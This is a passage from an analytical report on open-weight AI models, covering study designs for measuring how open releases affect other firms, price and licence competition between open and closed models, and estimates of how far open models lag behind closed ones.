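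### Comparing firms before and after a release

By studying more firms, researchers can replace some of this judgement with comparisons. The simplest approach is to measure a model's uptake after its release. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading laboratories should have to publish small versions of their models, calls the uptake of LLaMA a natural experiment. It reports about 15,800 citations and more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version. These figures show that people used LLaMA, but without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how many of them would otherwise have used another open model or trained their own.

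An event study follows an outcome period by period before and after an event. It helps to show whether a change had already begun. To separate the release from everything else going on at the time, researchers add a group of firms that the release should have affected less. Difference-in-differences then subtracts one group's change from the other's:

estimate = (exposed firms after − exposed firms before) − (other firms after − other firms before)

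The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Researchers can't test that directly, but if the groups were already diverging, the assumption is doubtful.

The closest precedent is a study of software, *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2016), which examined whether IBM had led American start-ups to release more open-source products. In 2005 IBM pledged to let open-source developers use a set of its patents free of charge. The patents were more relevant to some software markets than others, and the researchers measured each market's exposure by counting the relevant patents' claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent protects. They found that a market with 10% more pledged claims had 1% to 3% more open-source product launches by start-ups.

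Wen and colleagues ran two checks that would be useful for studying open weights. They looked at products under proprietary licences, which IBM's pledge did not cover, and found no corresponding increase. They also found no effect before March 2003, when the company SCO sued IBM over Linux and IBM began to defend open-source software more actively.

The first check would have to be interpreted differently for open weights, because companies can also use them in closed products. An increase in closed products would suggest that cheaper inputs mattered more than a changed attitude to openness. IBM's pledge probably worked mainly by reducing start-ups' legal costs, which isn't norm diffusion either.

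IBM also took several steps between 2003 and 2005, including a promise not to use its patents against the core of Linux. Wen and colleagues could not separate the effects of these steps and treated the patent pledge as a sign of IBM's whole strategy. Researchers studying Meta would face a similar problem, because an essay, a family of small models, an industry letter and a large open model all came out within three months in 2026.

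Researchers should measure firms' exposure to a release before it happens, since firms may change in response to it. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) did this for TensorFlow, the AI software that Google unexpectedly made free in November 2015, by using LinkedIn profiles to measure how many AI skills each company's staff already had. Among firms well placed to use AI, each additional 1% in these skills was associated with a rise of about $11 million in market value after the launch. Related skills that TensorFlow should not have affected showed no similar pattern.

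Rock's outcome is how investors valued companies, so it doesn't measure what those companies published. But researchers could use a similar measure for open weights by counting how many of a firm's engineers had already worked with the major developer's models.

### Constructing a comparison for a single firm

To study a single firm, such as Baidu after DeepSeek R1, researchers can use the synthetic control method, which combines several other firms into an artificial one with a similar history. Suppose a company published the weights of 20%, 30% and 40% of its models in three successive half-years. Company A published 10%, 20% and 30%, and company B published 30%, 40% and 50%. The average of A and B matches the first company exactly.

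A major developer then publishes a model. In the next half-year, A opens 40% of its models and B opens 50%, so the artificial company's rate is the average of the two, 45%. If the real company opens 65%, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points.

To judge whether such a gap is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison company as if it had been the one affected. With nine comparison companies, the company that was actually affected would have the largest gap by chance one time in ten, so the method can't produce strong statistical evidence with so few firms. Baidu had few close equivalents, and all of them were also exposed to DeepSeek's success.

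### Surprises and leaks

Major developers often time their releases for reasons that also affect their rivals, so researchers prefer to study events that nobody planned around. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether programmers got more done with the stronger model.

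Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used an older model throughout, measuring the share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3), so the data are consistent with no effect.

The study's design is more relevant here than its result. Access to Fable 5 disappeared and then returned, so any real effect of access should have disappeared and returned too. Hua also compared the weeks before the launch with the suspension. Nobody had the model in either period, so a clear difference would have pointed to some other cause. The difference was −2.6 points, and its interval included zero.

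Hua's result also illustrates a ceiling effect. Projects had accepted almost 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes before the model launched, which left little room for improvement. A study of open releases would have the same problem with DeepSeek, which already publishes its models, so Meta's influence could hardly make it more open. Firms with mixed or closed policies would be more informative.

Nobody can withdraw published weights for 19 days, so no open release can be reversed as cleanly. Governments can still restrict use of the weights in one place. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT by comparing Italian programmers with programmers in France or Portugal. If the United States had banned Chinese open models in July 2026, researchers could have similarly compared American firms that built on Qwen with those that did not.

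The LLaMA leak is the most useful unplanned event for this test because it made Meta's weights public more than four months before Meta chose to release Llama 2 openly. If firms responded as strongly to the leak as to Llama 2, the weights themselves probably mattered most. If firms that already had the leaked model responded more strongly to Llama 2, that would suggest Meta's example or its commercial licence made a difference.

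The comparison is confounded because Llama 2 was a better model than the leaked LLaMA and companies could legally use it in products. The leak also came about a week after Meta's announcement and 11 days before GPT-4, so a monthly count of releases could not separate the effects of the three events.

### Research activity after LLaMA

Habibi's study is the closest existing example of these methods applied to open weights. It compared language-model researchers with programmers outside AI and found that the researchers' activity on GitHub rose after LLaMA. Their activity dropped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, then rose and levelled off several weeks later, which is a plausible response to LLaMA. But their activity had already been growing somewhat faster than the comparison group's before the release, which gives some reason to doubt that LLaMA caused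 the rise. Allowing each group its own steady trend changed the estimate little, as did using a version of the synthetic control method that handles more complicated trends.

More research does not necessarily lead to more open releases. GitHub activity counts include code changes, reviews and discussions of problems, and a researcher could produce many of these while adapting LLaMA for a closed product. There is some sign of this in Habibi's data. Total activity rose among researchers in both universities and companies. Changes to public code rose clearly among academics, but the increase among company researchers was smaller and not statistically significant. The estimates are uncertain enough that the two groups may not differ, but the data don't show companies becoming more open.

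The study also ends about three months after the release, before many developers could have planned, trained and published a new model. It follows individuals, but companies decide whether to publish weights. Habibi's margins of error account for one person's activity being similar from week to week, but not for colleagues at one company responding together to a manager's decision.

Habibi chose programmers outside AI as the comparison group because they were unlikely to have responded to LLaMA. But because they worked outside AI, they may also have missed the excitement that followed ChatGPT and drew language-model researchers into new projects in early 2023. A study of open releases would need a comparison group of developers that felt the same excitement but had less to do with Meta's models, and few such developers existed.

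### An invented estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers divide smaller developers into those that had built on a major developer's earlier models (exposed) and those that had not (others). Each group released 50 models in the year before a major open release and 50 in the year after.

| Group | Open share before | Open share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed firms | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
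| Other firms | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 30 − 20, or 10 points. For a share p based on n releases, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four shares add up:

standard error = √[(0.24 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24) / 50] ≈ 0.136

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 27 points, in each direction, so it runs from roughly −17 to 37 points. The release may have made exposed firms much more open than they would otherwise have been, or somewhat less open.

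Each of the four groups of releases would need about 360 models for the confidence interval around an estimate of 10 points to exclude zero. Researchers would need about 730 models per group, or nearly 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Developers worldwide do not produce that many independent language models in two years, though they produce far more derivative ones.

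### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The calculation treats every release as a separate decision. Suppose instead that each group consists of ten firms, each with five releases in each year. A firm's usual policy largely cancels out when researchers compare it with itself, but a firm that changes its policy will probably change it for several models at once. If this gives a firm's releases in the same year a correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

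1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of releases per firm. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises from about 14 to 24 points, and the interval widens to roughly −36 to 56. Statisticians allow for this by clustering, or grouping the errors by firm, but the usual formulas are unreliable with only 20 firms.

More data would not remove three sources of bias:

- **Spillovers:** The other firms may respond to the release too. If it caused 5 of their 20 points, the true effect on exposed firms is 15 points, not 10.
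- **Common shocks:** Something else may affect exposed firms more. If American customers suddenly want American open models, both the major developer and the smaller ones that sell to those customers may respond, and the whole 10 points could come from that demand.
- **Anticipation:** Firms may act before the release. If two of the exposed firms' open models would have come out in the first year but waited to see what the major developer did, correcting for the delay reduces the estimate from 10 points to about 6. Firms that hurried to publish first would bias it in the opposite direction.

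Spillovers are a particular problem for a study of norm diffusion. Engineers at every company read the same news and attend the same conferences, so a new norm could reach both groups equally. In the example, a norm might account for the whole 20-point increase the groups share. Difference-in-differences subtracts that increase, whether a norm or an ordinary trend caused it. A study that measures exposure by who had built on Llama is therefore good at detecting the effect of cheaper inputs but poor at detecting the effect of norms.

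### A protocol for the next major release

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by publicly registering their method before the next major release, so that they can't later choose the comparison that gives the most interesting answer. They would first define the event, for example as the first time that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta publishes the weights of a model that scores within five points of the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. They would then record when the model was announced and when its weights were published, and use the earlier date to separate before from after.

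The researchers would choose about 40 smaller developers in advance, including some that have only sold closed models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, could help them compile the list. It also cites the AI Index, which tracks releases each year, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. Firms that go bankrupt or stop training models should stay in the study, because they may have been crowded out.

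A study of forty firms can detect only large effects. If 20 are exposed and 20 are not, and about 40% of each group publish, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 30 percentage points in each direction. To detect smaller effects, the researchers would have to repeat the study over several major releases and combine the results.

**Exposure.** A single measure would confuse the channels, so the protocol needs at least three, all recorded before the event:

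- **Technical:** how many of the firm's recent models derive from the major developer's weights or rely on its code.
- **Commercial:** how much of its income comes from selling access to models, and how much of its lead a free model of the expected quality would remove.
- **Social:** how many of its staff used to work for the major developer, and whether they share investors.

Norm diffusion should depend mainly on the social measure, the effect of cheaper inputs on the technical measure, and competitive responses on the commercial measure. The measures will overlap, since engineers who leave Meta probably keep using Llama.

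Every three months, each firm would write down which models it expected to finish in the next year, whether it would train them from scratch, and how likely it was to publish their weights. It would also say what it would do if the major developer opened its next model, and if that model stayed closed. These answers would directly record what the firm expected to release in each case, before anyone knew the outcome.

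Companies will not readily share such plans. A firm could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, a short code computed from the text, and reveal the plan a year later. If anyone had altered the text, it would no longer match the code. For firms that refuse, independent forecasters could estimate the same probabilities. Either source might be wrong, so researchers should first check how well the recorded probabilities predicted releases in quarters without a major event.

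Accurate stated plans would also make the study more precise. If each firm's true chance of publishing is either 10% or 90%, and the firm reports it, the variance around the stated plans is 0.09 per firm, compared with 0.25 if the study assumed a 50% chance for every firm. This makes the standard error 40% smaller, equivalent to having almost three times as many firms. A firm that publishes after reporting a 10% chance would also be worth investigating.

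After 3, 12 and 18 months, the researchers would check whether each firm had published weights and, if so, when, under what licence, and how the model scored relative to the frontier. Two people who did not know the firm's exposure would decide whether each model was a derivative. The researchers would also count closed releases, since the open share can rise simply because a firm cancels a closed product.

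**Interpretation.** The protocol should also say in advance which results would count against norm diffusion.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Firms carry out their recorded plans | The release had little effect of any kind |
| Only derivative models increase | Cheaper inputs |
| Open and closed releases rise in proportion | Cheaper inputs or general growth |
| Only firms that lost much of their lead change their plans | Competitive response |
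| Firms with similar customers change together, whatever their social ties | Common demand |
| Socially connected firms replace closed plans with open ones, without losing their lead or using the new weights | Norm diffusion |

Even the last result would need support from what people said at the time, because former colleagues may have told a firm that open releases were profitable. The firm would then have acted on what it learned rather than on a shared expectation. Interviewers could ask managers whether they would have released their models if nobody outside the company had cared.

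The researchers would also have to name the smallest effect that matters, say a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of socially connected firms that publish. If the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points, the result counts against norm diffusion large enough to matter. An interval from −36 to 56 points is inconclusive, and the registered plan should commit the researchers to reporting it that way.

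## How open and closed models compete for customers

An open release puts more pressure on a closed developer when that developer's customers can switch easily. In 2026 many customers could switch easily for routine work, and open models took most of the traffic in some marketplaces. Closed developers responded mainly by lowering prices and improving their products, and kept the weights of their best models private.

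### How open weights lower prices

A closed developer decides who may sell its model and at what price. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any inference provider with enough chips can sell the same model. If one provider charges well above its costs, another can take its customers by charging a little less. With enough providers and chips, the price falls towards the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training. A closed competitor can then charge the open model's price plus whatever its customers think the difference in quality is worth.

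Kimi K3's price had not fallen when its weights came out on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. A price war takes longer than a day, but hosts also have less room to cut K3's price because Moonshot asks the larger ones for a share of their revenue. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, puts the share Moonshot wants at up to 30%. If a job costs a host c to run and Moonshot takes a share s of the price, the host breaks even at a price of

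c / (1 − s)

A host that pays a 30% revenue share must charge at least $10 to break even on a job that costs $7 to run. Moonshot doesn't pay this share, so it can undercut any host with similar costs.

Prices of open models can also rise. Mozilla reports that on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price. Other hosts can undercut such an increase only if they have spare chips. Over the long term, prices are still falling steeply. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model comparable to GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Open weights probably contributed to this fall, but so did better chips, smaller models and competition among closed developers.

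### Prices and scores of four models

The table compares two open and two closed models using list prices from July and August 2026. The example job has 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5's price is calculated from Mozilla's finding that the best open model, Kimi K3, cost 30% as much.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Example job | Score |
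|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open, July | $3 / $15 | $24 | 2 points below Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | About $10 / $50 | About $80 | 2 points above Kimi K3 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open, October | Each host sets its own | Varies | Below Kimi K3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | $1.25 / $4.25 | $8 | About 1 point above Muse Spark Open |

Fable 5 costs $56 more than K3 for this job. A company whose programmers cost $100 an hour would still spend less overall with Fable 5 if it saved them more than 34 minutes. A million tokens of output is as long as several novels, so a slightly better model could easily save that much time on difficult work.

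Some closed models cost less than open ones. Muse Spark 1.2 costs a third as much as K3, and Willison (2026) lists smaller closed models that are cheaper still. The example job would cost $1.80 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $2.25 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Meta's price for Muse Spark 1.2 limits what hosts can charge for Muse Spark Open, except to customers who want to fine-tune the model or avoid depending on Meta.

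List prices are an imperfect guide to cost because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it produces much longer answers.

### Why market-share figures disagree

Figures for the 2026 market differ widely. In one, open models account for 63% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter, and in another, three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' production use.

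The 63% figure comes from RedMonk, which attributes it only to "one report." RedMonk says the share rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% about a month before it published its survey. The passage is about Chinese open-weight models, so the share for all open models may be higher. Mozilla similarly reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens were open, and that Chinese developers had built seven of them.

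OpenRouter lets customers reach hundreds of models through one interface, so it attracts people who compare prices and switch often. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

The 88% figure appears in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article by Hrant Kostanyan, who leads AI governance work at Reflection, an open-weight developer. Kostanyan credits it to a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has backed Anthropic. Menlo's estimate covers US enterprises that use language models through an API in their products and operations, so it leaves out experiments, foreign companies and businesses that run open models themselves.

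Reflection and Menlo both have reasons to prefer a high figure. Kostanyan uses it to argue that the market is dangerously concentrated and needs open models, while Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, benefits if the leading closed developers look dominant. These incentives don't make the figure wrong. But the other 12% doesn't all belong to open models, since smaller closed developers also sell API access.

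| Source of data | Finding | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 63% of enterprise tokens went to open models, apparently Chinese ones | Customers of one marketplace |
| Vercel | Open models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 | Applications that reach models through Vercel's gateway |
| Menlo Ventures | Three providers had about 88% of use | US enterprises using APIs in production |
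| Mozilla and SlashData | 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones | Surveyed developers, half of whom used both |
| Ramp | Spending on open models grew at a "marginal but meaningful" rate | Businesses that use Ramp's expense platform |

Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Vercel's figures, reported in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), imply that closed models had 93% of the traffic on its gateway in December 2025. That is close to Menlo's estimate from the same year, although Vercel's customers are not a sample of American enterprises.

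Tokens and spending also give different answers. If open models have a share t of tokens and closed tokens cost r times as much, open models' share of spending is

t / (t + r(1 − t))

Fable 5's tokens cost about 3.3 times as much as K3's. At those prices, open models with 63% of tokens would receive only 34% of spending. If closed tokens cost 12.5 times as much as open ones, the same 63% would be 12% of spending, and the two headline figures could describe the same customers. Kostanyan's article gives Menlo's figure as a share of "usage", which could mean tokens, requests or money.

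The Ramp figure comes from *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), which includes an interview with Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian. Kharazian sees little threat to the leading closed developers and says adoption jumps when a new Chinese model gets attention. Spending data probably miss some use of open models, because a company that runs one on rented machines may pay for it through its ordinary cloud bill.

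No single percentage therefore measures how much of the market open models have taken. The OpenRouter and Vercel figures show that many customers who can switch easily did so in 2026. Kulp's interviews in August suggest that large companies were still mostly experimenting.

### How open developers keep some of the revenue

Open developers also host their own models, and some earn substantial revenue from it. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Demand for its API soon strained its computing supply, and some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access. When a developer lacks the chips to serve every customer, it loses little if outside hosts serve the rest.

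A developer can also sell the model for a while before anyone else has the weights. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own platform from 16 to 27 July. The policy blog Interconnected reports that demand forced Moonshot to pause new sign-ups, so it could not take full advantage of those 11 days. RedMonk thinks developers now delay releasing weights more often for commercial reasons than for safety reviews.

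Meta and Alibaba publish some models and keep stronger ones to sell. In August, Meta published the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, interprets this as a way to get Meta's models onto hardware the company does not control. The open model gives customers a reason to try the company's products, but some will never pay for the flagship if the free model meets their needs.

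### Whom the $20 million clauses cover

The revenue gates on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are both set at $20 million, but published accounts differ on whether this means monthly or yearly revenue.

K3's licence, which Willison quotes, requires a company to get a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. That total includes revenue unrelated to K3. The company needs the agreement before it uses K3 or a derivative model for any commercial purpose, not just hosting. A bank that only runs K3 internally does not need one, however large it is.

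Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 did have a monthly threshold, which may explain some of the confusion. Companies whose products earned more than $20 million a month, or had more than 100 million monthly users, had to display the name "Kimi K2" but did not need a separate agreement. Interconnected notes that K3's licence has a similar display rule.

For Muse Spark Open, Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms" and gives no threshold. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the gate applies to companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert instead describes a threshold of $20 million a month across the whole business of any company deploying the model. These three invented companies show what depends on the difference:

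| Company | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open, according to Riley | Muse Spark Open, according to Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that sells the model and earns $30 million a year | Agreement needed | Agreement needed | No agreement needed |
| Software company that earns $300 million a year, puts the model in its product and sells no model access | No agreement needed | No agreement needed | Agreement needed |
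| Cloud company that earns $300 million a year and sells access to other models, but uses this one only in its own software product | Agreement needed | No agreement needed | Agreement needed |

Riley's account is more plausible. It resembles the text of K3's clause, and Riley says explicitly that developers can ship the model inside their own software without paying. Such gates are also usually meant to collect a share of what hosts earn, which fits a rule for hosts better than one for every large business. Only the licence text can settle the question, though, so a company near either threshold should not rely on a summary.

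Interconnected calls K3's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Exploring ChatGPT reports that by early August, Chinasoft International had disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement with Moonshot, and DigitalOcean's chief executive had confirmed a commercial agreement. Neither company gave a percentage.

These agreements also make it easier for governments to restrict Chinese models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading open weights may count as an exempt transfer of information. But an American host's contract to sell Moonshot's model is a business transaction, which the US government could more clearly block through sanctions or rules on foreign technology.

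Licence terms that let developers charge hosts for open weights seem to be spreading. While Moonshot was negotiating with hosts in August, Alibaba was preparing similar terms for Qwen3.8-Max. Meta adopted such terms in October, and in December Amazon published Ergo under a revenue-sharing licence, a type Florian Brand called increasingly common. Developers may be copying one another, or each may have noticed independently that hosts were earning money from its work. If they are copying one another, they are spreading a practice that makes each release less open.

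Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's licence and says almost nobody obeyed earlier rules about displaying a model's name. Hosts advertise which models they sell, so a developer can at least find the hosts that owe it money. In December Lambert still did not know whether revenue sharing was working for the developers that had tried it.

### How closed developers respond

Meta's closed models are the clearest example of competition on price. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Muse Spark 1.1 as cheaper than comparable models. With version 1.2, Meta offered discounts of 92% on input and 95% on output to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. An open developer would find it hard to match this offer through outside hosts, because the hosts receive the data. But Meta was also new to selling API access, so it would probably have needed low prices even if every competing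 model had been closed.

Small open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma make customers who want to run a model themselves less likely to turn to a competitor. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls Gemma 4 "a wild success".

Closed developers also sell products built around their models. Programmers hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Interconnects argues that these companies can train better models with what they learn from this use. Mozilla says closed services usually come with security certification, compliance with US health-privacy rules and an option not to store customers' data. An inference provider can offer the same guarantees for an open model, but a company that runs the weights itself has to arrange them.

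A closed developer can use all of these tactics without publishing its best model, so a researcher who looked only for new open releases would miss much of how one developer's release affects others.

### Whether the model becomes a commodity

A product is a commodity when customers treat all suppliers' versions as interchangeable and buy the cheapest. Some buyers already describe language models this way. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything uses AI to build apps, told Gillin that most of the work agents do isn't hard, and that using frontier models for all of it is like "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, said open and frontier models were almost equally accurate on enterprise tasks, though he cited DevRev's own benchmark.

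RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough for the job. It considers Kimi K3 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and sees little difference between Opus 4.8 and the stronger Fable 5 on many tasks. If a company's tasks don't get harder, each generation of open models will be able to do more of them.

Closed models keep a clearer advantage on difficult work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. According to Interconnects, closed models also tend to be more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores, especially when a person keeps giving them new kinds of problems.

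The value of reliability depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an open model costs $0.30 per task and fails 10% of the time, while a closed one costs $1.00 and fails 7% of the time. The closed model costs $0.70 more per task and prevents three failures in every hundred tasks, so it is worth buying if a failure costs more than $0.70 / 0.03, or about $23. A company might choose the open model to sort support requests and the closed one to review contracts.

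Ease of use also keeps customers with closed models. In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When developers reported difficulties with open models, 27% named high computing costs, 23% named complex deployment, and 17% named inadequate performance. Developers who had given up on open models also differed from other developers mainly in their complaints about running the models. Hosting companies can take over much of this work, so closed models' advantage in ease of use will probably shrink faster than their lead on difficult tasks.

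Open models can limit what closed developers charge even the customers who stay, because a customer that has tested an alternative can bargain harder. Smartsheet, which makes software for managing work, mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that most software vendors are probably considering open models as a hedge against changes in the prices of frontier models.

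The market seems more likely to split by task than to become entirely a commodity. Interconnects expects open models to gain in repetitive automation and closed ones to dominate as assistants to knowledge workers. Open developers may still earn little from routine tasks, because small closed models compete for the same work and hosts compete with the developers. Unlike Nvidia and Amazon, Moonshot has no chip or cloud business to make up for low model prices, so if revenue sharing brings in too little, it will have a stronger reason to keep its next flagship closed.

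## How open releases affect the spread of capabilities

A business that runs Kimi K3 on rented machines can do work that only customers of closed developers could do a few months earlier. Publishing weights is one of several ways a capability reaches people outside the company that first developed it. How much a release speeds this up depends on how soon the capability would have reached them another way.

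### Routes from one closed model to many users

Closed developers usually reach a new level of capability first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and eventually they have models with similar capabilities. The table lists the ways other laboratories can catch up.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Example |
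|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Proof that something is possible | Meta's OPT, built to match GPT-3 |
| Published methods | A recipe that saves failed experiments | DeepSeek's paper on how it trained R1 |
| Staff movement | Experience that nobody wrote down | Mistral's founders, two of whom had worked on LLaMA |
| Distillation | Part of a model's behaviour, copied from its outputs | Stanford's Alpaca, trained on an OpenAI model's answers |
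| Leak or theft | The weights, without permission | LLaMA in March 2023 |
| Open weights | The weights, with permission | Kimi K3 |

Published methods and experienced recruits help an organisation build a model, provided it also has chips, data and money. Open weights let people use a model someone else has built. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, a bank that runs its K3 model could keep using it and fine-tune it for new tasks, but could not train a successor. Distillation falls between the two, because it gives a developer its own model, but the developer still depends on someone else for a better teacher model.

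Releasing a model's weights can spread its use very quickly. By August 2026 the inference provider Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The ability to build models spreads more slowly, as Cottier expected with OPT-175B and BLOOM.

### Measuring the open-closed gap

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used this index to estimate how far the best open models were behind:

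1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the open model with the highest score so far.
2. It looked back for the most recent day on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It counted the days between the two dates and averaged the result over the whole period.

Epoch found that open models took an average of four months to reach the point where closed models were "not significantly better", but its test for this was lenient. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

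The choice of rule affects how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so on a strict comparison K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so the generous rule could count the two models as level.

Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The choice of matching rule changes the 2026 figure by two months, so the one-month increase is weak evidence that the gap has widened.

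Another 2026 analysis measures the gap between closed and open models on each test separately, using about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. On most tests, it sets score thresholds 5 percentage points apart. The gap is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 passed on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

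Open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The method counts only the steps that open models have already passed, so it can't show how long they will take to match today's best closed models.

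Cloutier and colleagues report the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, in each era, open models matched the first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, while Kimi K2.6 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

The second figure depends on which model is used as the starting point. Gemini 3 Pro came out six days before Opus 4.5 and has a higher score on Epoch's index, and K2.6 had not matched it by April. Cloutier and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model to match and got 6 months. Their halving rule is a poor basis for predicting the next gap because it rests on only three eras, and the figure for the last one changes with the starting model.

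### Later measurements

Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, used data from the evaluator METR on how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months. If the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla calculates, the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

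When closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open ones can therefore do tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla's fit also shows the length of tasks open models can do doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such steady convergence seems doubtful, because the gap Epoch measures has not shrunk since its first estimate.

Two studies measure how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of open models up to June 2026. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version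 of Epoch's index.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
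| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Raschka | Progress Index on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 64 days behind. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. A gap measured on launch days is therefore smaller than one averaged over every day, which is how Epoch measures it. On launch day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek R1 was 130.

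AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

### Why public tests may flatter open models

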